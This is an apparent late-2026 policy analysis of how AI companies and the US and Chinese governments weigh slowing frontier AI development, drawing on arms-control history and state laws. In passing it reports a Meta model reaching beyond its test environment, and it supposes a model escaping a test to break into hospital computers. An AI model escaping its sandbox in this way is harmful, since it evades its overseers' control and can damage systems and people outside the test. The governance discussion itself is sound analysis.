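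Amodei and OpenAI did not agree on who would run the arrangement. Amodei wants a law, while OpenAI left open how its thresholds would be enforced and what part governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and it published its own record as a first step. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss some kinds of improvement, such as better step-by-step reasoning. Nobody else can check the figures, because OpenAI calculated them on its private code. Publishing them still gave rivals some information about OpenAI's progress, which a company that cared only about its lead would have withheld.

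OpenAI, one of the main participants in the Accord, also complained that it was making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It wrote this two months after the Accord's six signatories had agreed to meet regularly and set standards, so any contact they had had by then had not given OpenAI the assurance it wanted.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, although a Google manager, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic also released a model ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more in November, and the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that OpenAI kept releasing frontier models too. Both companies said they meant to pace their work, not stop it. Releases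 are a poor measure of pace, because a developer may have done most of the training for a November model before September, so Google's releases don't show that it ignored Hassabis's statement. Training schedules would be better evidence, but companies seldom publish them.

Meta and Musk's company have revealed less about their positions. Both Musk and Zuckerberg signed the Accord, which Zuckerberg called a starting point for industry-wide standards, and Musk endorsed Amodei's essay. Meta has also disclosed a test in which one of its models reached beyond the test environment. None of this shows whether either company would accept a delay, and it would be unsafe to assume they would act as OpenAI and Anthropic have.

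### Which measures companies have accepted

Most of this record fits the hypothesis that companies readily accept measures that burden them little and are easy to reverse, but rarely accept burdensome ones that bind several companies together. The next table sorts the main steps of 2026 from least to most burdensome. The order is a rough judgement, based partly on what the companies have said about themselves.

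| Step | Cost | Did it depend on rivals? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Accord's four layers | Low | Signed together, but each company's duties stand alone | Six companies signed |
| 14-day wait | Low at present | No | Anthropic adopted it |
| Publishing a record of perplexity | Low to moderate | No | OpenAI did it |
| Embedded evaluators | Low to moderate | No, though OpenAI followed Anthropic | Anthropic in full, OpenAI in part |
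| Pauses in frontier training | Moderate | No | OpenAI, twice |
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Moderate to high | No | Anthropic |
| 60- to 90-day wait for all | High later on | Yes, through a law | Proposed |
| Capability checkpoints for all | Possibly very high | Yes | Proposed |

The hypothesis fits the top and bottom of the table. The only thing that six companies signed together requires little of them, and no group of rivals has adopted anything in the last two rows. The middle is more surprising, because companies acted alone whenever they took a step that slowed them down. If developers cared only about being overtaken, they should have taken those steps together, since a company that slows down alone bears the whole loss.

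Several things may explain this. A company that acts alone can stop at any time, and both OpenAI and Anthropic kept the right to decide when their delays would end. Acting alone also avoids the antitrust problems of an agreement to slow down. And the delays benefited the companies in some ways, such as better protection against theft, which partly offset the burden. Companies seem willing to accept a moderate burden as long as they control it. The hypothesis therefore needs changing, because companies have so far avoided burdens that somebody else could force them to keep bearing.

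Anthropic may also have been able to give up more because it was ahead. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. A follower that lost four months might drop out of the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader with a small lead gives up little by slowing down.

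The lack of burdensome joint steps by companies is weaker evidence that they would refuse them than it looks, because companies have had few firm offers. If they would accept one offer in five, the chance of two failures in a row would be 64%, so two failures would tell us very little. Ten failures in a row would happen only about 11% of the time, so after ten it would be reasonable to think that one in five was too optimistic. A proposed law is not quite a firm offer, since a company can praise it without knowing whether Congress will pass it.

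### Whether the early steps build trust

A more hopeful reading is that companies take the easy steps alone first because those steps make the harder joint ones possible. OpenAI followed Anthropic in letting in outside evaluators, and each company has since published something that helps others judge how fast it is moving. If developers hold back mainly because they cannot see what their rivals are doing, these are the right steps to start with.

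The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a similar approach to the Cold War in 1962. He thought one side could reduce tension by making a series of small concessions without waiting for an agreement. It should announce each one in advance, invite the other side to respond, carry it out on schedule and make it easy to verify. The concessions should be small enough that the first side could still defend itself if the other took advantage.

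By these standards, bringing in the evaluators was a good first move. Amodei announced the plan beforehand, invited rivals to follow and kept his word within weeks, and METR can say publicly what it finds. The six-week delay was a worse move, because Anthropic explained it publicly only after it had begun and rivals cannot check it directly. The 14-day wait falls in between, because Anthropic has published the rule but also decides what counts as safety work, which is exempt.

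Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February, so rivals may reasonably put less trust in a new one. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes does not. However, Anthropic delayed a model in the autumn when no policy required it to, so in that case the weaker promise did not make the company less cautious.

The two readings lead to different predictions for 2027. If the early steps build trust, another leading developer should match the 14-day wait or announce a delay of its own, and the steps should become more demanding as each company sees the others keep their word. If companies accept only sacrifices that they control, they will go on announcing separate measures about as large as the current ones and stop when a rival gets close. OpenAI first responded to the waiting period by proposing thresholds for everyone, without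 adopting a wait itself, but it had only a few hours to consider its response. An earlier test will come in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether to start training or extend its delay while its rivals carry on.

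## How the United States, China and other governments have weighed it

A government can order every developer in its territory to slow down on the same day, so none of them has to go first. But it has no such authority over other governments, so it faces the same problem with them.

### How a state's position differs from a company's

A company that falls behind in AI loses customers and investors, but a state may also lose the ability to defend itself, so its officials see a rival's lead as a danger even if the rival never uses it. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has handled much of the AI diplomacy with China, said that American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

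No court can make the United States or China keep a promise, as a court can with companies that sign a contract, so each government has to notice a breach and respond to it alone. Governments have more ways to respond than companies do. They can raise tariffs, withhold chips or send spies, and they do not have to worry about competition law.

The United States and China both have some power over their own developers. Since 2023, China has required companies to register many public chatbots with its regulators, though those rules mostly govern content. The United States has export controls, which it used against Anthropic in June 2026.

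Governments also change. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor could abandon whatever he had promised.

### Why a leader may refuse and a follower may accept

The leading country gives up more by slowing down. It expects to win anyway, so an agreement mainly offers it a lower risk of disaster, and it has little reason to agree unless it believes that risk is real. The country behind gives up a race it will probably lose, and in return the gap stops widening and it gains time to build up its own industry.

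Either side may later change its mind. A leader becomes keener on an agreement if its lead is shrinking or an accident frightens it, while a follower loses interest when it thinks it can overtake. In 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan accepted the smallest share partly because it could not afford to match American shipbuilding. By 1934 its navy no longer accepted an inferior position, and the government gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty.

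### What Trump and Xi agreed

Chinese President Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation on AI followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and China then announced that the two countries would start an official dialogue. The think tank CSIS noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that the United States had issued no similar statement. But Bessent had told a television interviewer that the two countries would set up a "protocol", partly to keep advanced models away from non-state groups. The first session took place in September during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

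Xi visited Washington later that month. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the same two things, but called the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would qualify for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Neither government promised to limit what its companies build.

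The two leaders sounded much further apart. Xi said both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control", as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He thought China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and said some people put the lead at two years.

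Xi's statement committed China to very little, since a country can develop AI as fast as it likes and still say that humans are in control. China would lose less than the United States if both slowed down. The governments also disagree about who should write any wider rules. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), while Trump rejects "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported.

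The incident channel could be useful even if neither country slows down. If an American company's model escaped during a test and broke into Chinese hospital computers, officials in Beijing might mistake the break-in for a military attack. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But American officials would have to admit the escape before they fully understood it, and Chinese officials would have to believe them.

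### What the November meeting produced

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand he expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would have been a step towards common standards, but the results officials announced were different.

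Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The agreement is broader than the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons, but VOA reported that it did not appear in any written statement. It would also be hard to check, because a foreign government cannot see whether an officer in a command centre made a decision or merely approved one made by a machine. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents, and waiting for a person would give up some of that speed.

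Trump then announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new position for Trump, but reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Two months after refusing to slow AI development, he had accepted the idea of shared limits but had not committed to a specific one. He could negotiate directly with China and still reject global regulation, and a deal between two countries would be simpler to reach than one among nearly 200.

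The Chinese account of the meeting is more general. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### How far ahead the United States is

Trump's estimate of the American lead is about twice as long as an independent one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind. It estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months, much nearer to Trump's figure, if they could not follow the American companies closely. Trump may therefore be roughly right about how far behind China would be on its own, but overestimate how long it would take China to match a new American model.

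ChinaTalk compares the Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to avoid the wind. They train their models on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. They also copy methods that American companies have shown to work, and get some information through published research, gossip and spying.

If Chinese progress depends this much on American progress, an American slowdown would slow China too. Suppose that learning from American models puts Chinese developers six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, and that American companies hold back new models for an extra six months of testing. Chinese developers would then wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. However, delaying releases does not slow development inside the American companies, and it would not stop leaks through spies or researchers who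 talk too freely.

Limits on computing power would slow development itself. ChinaTalk expects them to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because each improvement takes several times as much computing power as the one before. If a model gains one level of capability for every tenfold increase in computing power, a developer that gives up half of its computing power loses only 0.3 of a level. China is also short of chips, so it could not easily speed up in response.

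The United States could therefore begin to slow down without waiting for China to sign an agreement. That weakens the most common argument in Washington against domestic limits. But this conclusion rests on estimates that could soon be out of date, especially if Chinese developers come to rely less on American models.

### How chip controls affect China's incentive to agree

American export controls are one reason China is short of chips. In November, Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced American AI chip that China could buy, and only under licence. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while China tried to build its own chip industry. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these licensed products to China, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. A day earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted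 Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reported that China's commerce ministry called the restriction an attempt to suppress the country's AI development.

The controls could make China more or less willing to accept limits. They reduce its chance of winning a race, so it has less to lose by stopping. But they also leave it further behind, so an agreement that preserved the current ranking would be worse for it. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Peter Salib (2026) argues that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

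Suppose, with invented numbers, that coming first in the AI race is worth 1 to a country, coming second is worth 0.3, and a disaster is worth 0 to both countries. Racing carries a 20% risk of disaster, and an agreement cuts that risk to 5%. If the countries race, China has a 40% chance of coming first without chip controls and a 20% chance with them. Before allowing for the risk of disaster, an agreement is worth 0.3 to China, or 0.45 with better terms, such as access to more chips under inspection.

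| | China races | Agreement that keeps China second | Agreement on better terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chip controls | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Chip controls | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

China refuses to stay second in either case. It accepts the better terms only if the alternative is a race under chip controls. If the American share falls by as much as China's rises, the United States gets 0.81 from that agreement and 0.69 from racing, so it should sign too. But an American president who thought there was no danger would refuse, because he or she would value racing at 0.86 and the agreement at 0.85.

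The example depends on an American promise to relax the controls in return for limits on AI. So far the governments have mostly kept the two subjects apart. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the news agency AFP that discussing chips in separate meetings could create a better atmosphere for the AI talks, according to TAG24. Separate meetings may help with an incident channel, which requires little of each side. But they would remove one of the main things the United States can offer in return for a speed limit.

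American politicians and companies also want the controls for their own sake. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage in computing power. A larger lead would give American companies more room to slow down safely, but it would also make the government less willing to share anything with China. The controls lose their value as a bargaining tool if China learns to make comparable chips, and Trump has said China would make its own if the United States did not sell them.

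Other disputes could interrupt the talks. The trade truce between the United States and China expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. At the end of November, the United States announced plans for new 20% tariffs and China restricted exports of some advanced robots, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*.

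### From a ban on narrow uses to a full pause

Amodei describes a range of possible international agreements, from bans on particular dangerous uses of AI to a full pause in its development. The understanding on military decisions is near the lower end. Shared methods for testing models would require more openness, and a joint limit on the speed of development would require much more. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty near the upper end, which relies on a coalition led by the United States and China.

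Countries can agree more easily on the lower levels, but those would do little to slow the race. A ban on letting AI launch missiles, for example, would leave companies free to develop more capable models as fast as before. Amodei therefore also wants countries to consider slower progress, and argues that the leader would lose little of its advantage by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast.

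A simple calculation supports him up to a point. Suppose American developers gain four levels of capability a year and are two levels, or six months, ahead. China also gains four levels a year, two from its own research and two from following the United States. Its gains from following are always half the American rate.

| American speed, in levels a year | Chinese speed | Time until China catches up |
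|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | Never |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4 years |
| 2 | 3 | 2 years |
| 0 | 2 | 1 year |

The United States would lose a quarter of its lead in the first year if it slowed AI development by a quarter, and the whole lead if it stopped. If China did not depend on American progress at all, it would catch up in two years with the slowdown and in six months with a full stop.

Amodei's claim is therefore plausible for a slowdown of a year or two. It is weaker if AI systems begin to speed up AI research sharply, because the first country to reach that stage could pull away. A military planner might worry more about a rival reaching that stage first than about a slightly smaller lead today, but should also worry about losing control of the technology in the process.

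### What arms control adds

Rivals in the nuclear arms race faced similar choices. In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the mines, and its inspectors could go anywhere. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its own bombs, but only after these controls were working.

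The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. Under Baruch's timetable, the Soviets would have had to admit inspectors and stop their own bomb project while the Americans still had their weapons, and the Americans would always know how to build more. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its first bomb in August 1949. Nobody had ever run an international authority of this kind, and checking compliance would have required sending foreigners across one of the most closed countries in the world. But the Soviet Union might well have rejected the plan for its unequal terms alone, even if a similar authority had already succeeded elsewhere.

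A more modest agreement, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, came 17 years later, in 1963. It stopped the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three countries had already tried much of this by informally suspending all their tests in late 1958. That trial failed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, but they still agreed to the treaty less than two years later.

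Compliance with the treaty was also easy to verify, because aircraft could collect radioactive dust from an atmospheric explosion far outside the country responsible. Small underground tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes, so a complete ban would have needed on-site inspections. The United States asked for seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. The two countries left underground tests out of the treaty, and both then carried out more tests than they had before it. The ban reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

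The two governments had also set up a direct communication link that summer, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 more dangerous. The new AI channel resembles that link. The test ban followed within weeks, but the fear both governments had felt over Cuba probably explains both steps better than the link explains the ban.

The SALT I agreements of 1972 set the first limits on long-range missiles. One of them froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers for five years. Although the limits were new, each country had been photographing the other's launch sites from space for about a decade. They promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, which let them check compliance without inspectors.

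The freeze let the Soviet Union keep about 2,400 launchers and the United States about 1,700. The United States accepted this partly because it was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile, which the agreement did not restrict. Satellite images could show launch silos but not the warheads inside a missile. Both countries then added thousands of warheads.

Visibility distinguishes the successes from the failure better than precedent does, since the missile freeze was new too. Governments limited what they could see from outside, then competed in whatever they had left out. A limit on large data centres could have the same weakness. Inspectors can find the buildings, but a country could keep improving its algorithms inside them, much as the superpowers added warheads to a fixed number of missiles.

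Negotiators would also have less time to reach an agreement on AI than the superpowers had on nuclear weapons, because AI systems, unlike nuclear weapons, can help design better ones. The superpowers took 26 years to get from Baruch's proposal to the missile freeze.

### State and European laws as small-scale trials

Domestic laws have already tested some parts of the arrangement, because they apply to every large developer that does business in the place concerned.

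| Law | Start | Main duties | Direct power over development or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | None |
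| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible a year later | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Regulators can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market |

None of the four limits the pace of AI development. They are precedents for incident reports, published standards and audits, which are the less demanding parts of the arrangement. The European law comes closest to giving regulators the power to block dangerous models, but it covers only what companies sell in Europe, so a developer could keep training a model in California and release it outside Europe.

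The American laws suggest that legislators will build on an untested example. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, before California's law had taken effect, so New York copied the approach without seeing any results. Illinois then went further by becoming the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A precedent can apparently help before anyone knows whether the law makes AI safer, because it gives legislators a text to start from and shows that a governor will sign it.

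But politicians weakened the state laws before accepting them. California's governor vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024. New York's legislature originally approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the final law lowered the maximum to $1 million, a small amount for a company with billions in revenue. Governments can also become hesitant about an untested rule after passing it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing some of the AI Act's other rules, for high-risk uses such as hiring, before they had taken effect.

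These laws will soon produce better evidence. If companies in New York report incidents promptly, officials elsewhere will know that a 72-hour deadline can work. If auditors in Illinois find only what companies had already disclosed, critics will have more reason to think audits are a formality.

### Prospects in the new Congress

The Republicans lost ground in the November 2026 elections, and Democrats will have the majority when the new Congress meets in January. Some Democrats want to go much further than Amodei. According to VOA, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and wrote that "it can't wait until 2027". KJZZ reported that voters in both parties had shown they oppose unlimited data centre growth. That opposition could help a bill to slow AI, though people who object to noise and pollution near their homes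 may not care how quickly models improve.

A bill usually needs 60 of the 100 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and then the president's signature. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Any strong AI law before 2029 will therefore need either Trump's consent or many Republicans willing to defy him. His talk of joint guardrails makes consent a little more likely than it looked in September, but he has not said he would accept limits on American companies alone.

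A law on disclosure and audits has the best chance. It would resemble what three states have already passed, and the FRONTIER Act gives its supporters a starting point in both parties. The hardest question may be what happens to the state laws. Many companies want one national rule to replace them, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei also opposes broad preemption, in which a federal law cancels state laws without adequately replacing them. Congress could trade a stronger national standard for limits on what states may add, or spend two years arguing about the terms.

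A mandatory waiting period or checkpoint system is less likely. No state has tried one, the cost could be high, and Trump's adviser David Sacks has attacked Amodei's version. Congress could still prepare for one by funding research on measurement or giving an agency the staff to judge safety cases. A ban on superintelligence is very unlikely while Trump is president, unless an accident changes his mind.

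Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI has advised the US government, expect such an accident. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris describes a failure that leaves 93 million people without power for a month and kills two million. He thinks Trump would then negotiate directly with Xi. Harris is unusual among people who predict that a crisis will bring agreement in saying roughly how bad it would be. He also warns that the United States cannot yet confidently verify that China has stopped, so the two leaders might agree to a pause that neither could trust.

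He thinks a formal treaty has no chance because two thirds of the Senate would have to approve it. President Nixon submitted the 1972 missile freeze to Congress as an executive agreement, which needed only a majority in each chamber, and Congress approved it within four months. Trump could do the same with an AI agreement, and many Democrats would probably vote for it. If they did, the outcome would depend less on the new Congress than on whether Trump and Xi can agree on steps that each can see the other taking.
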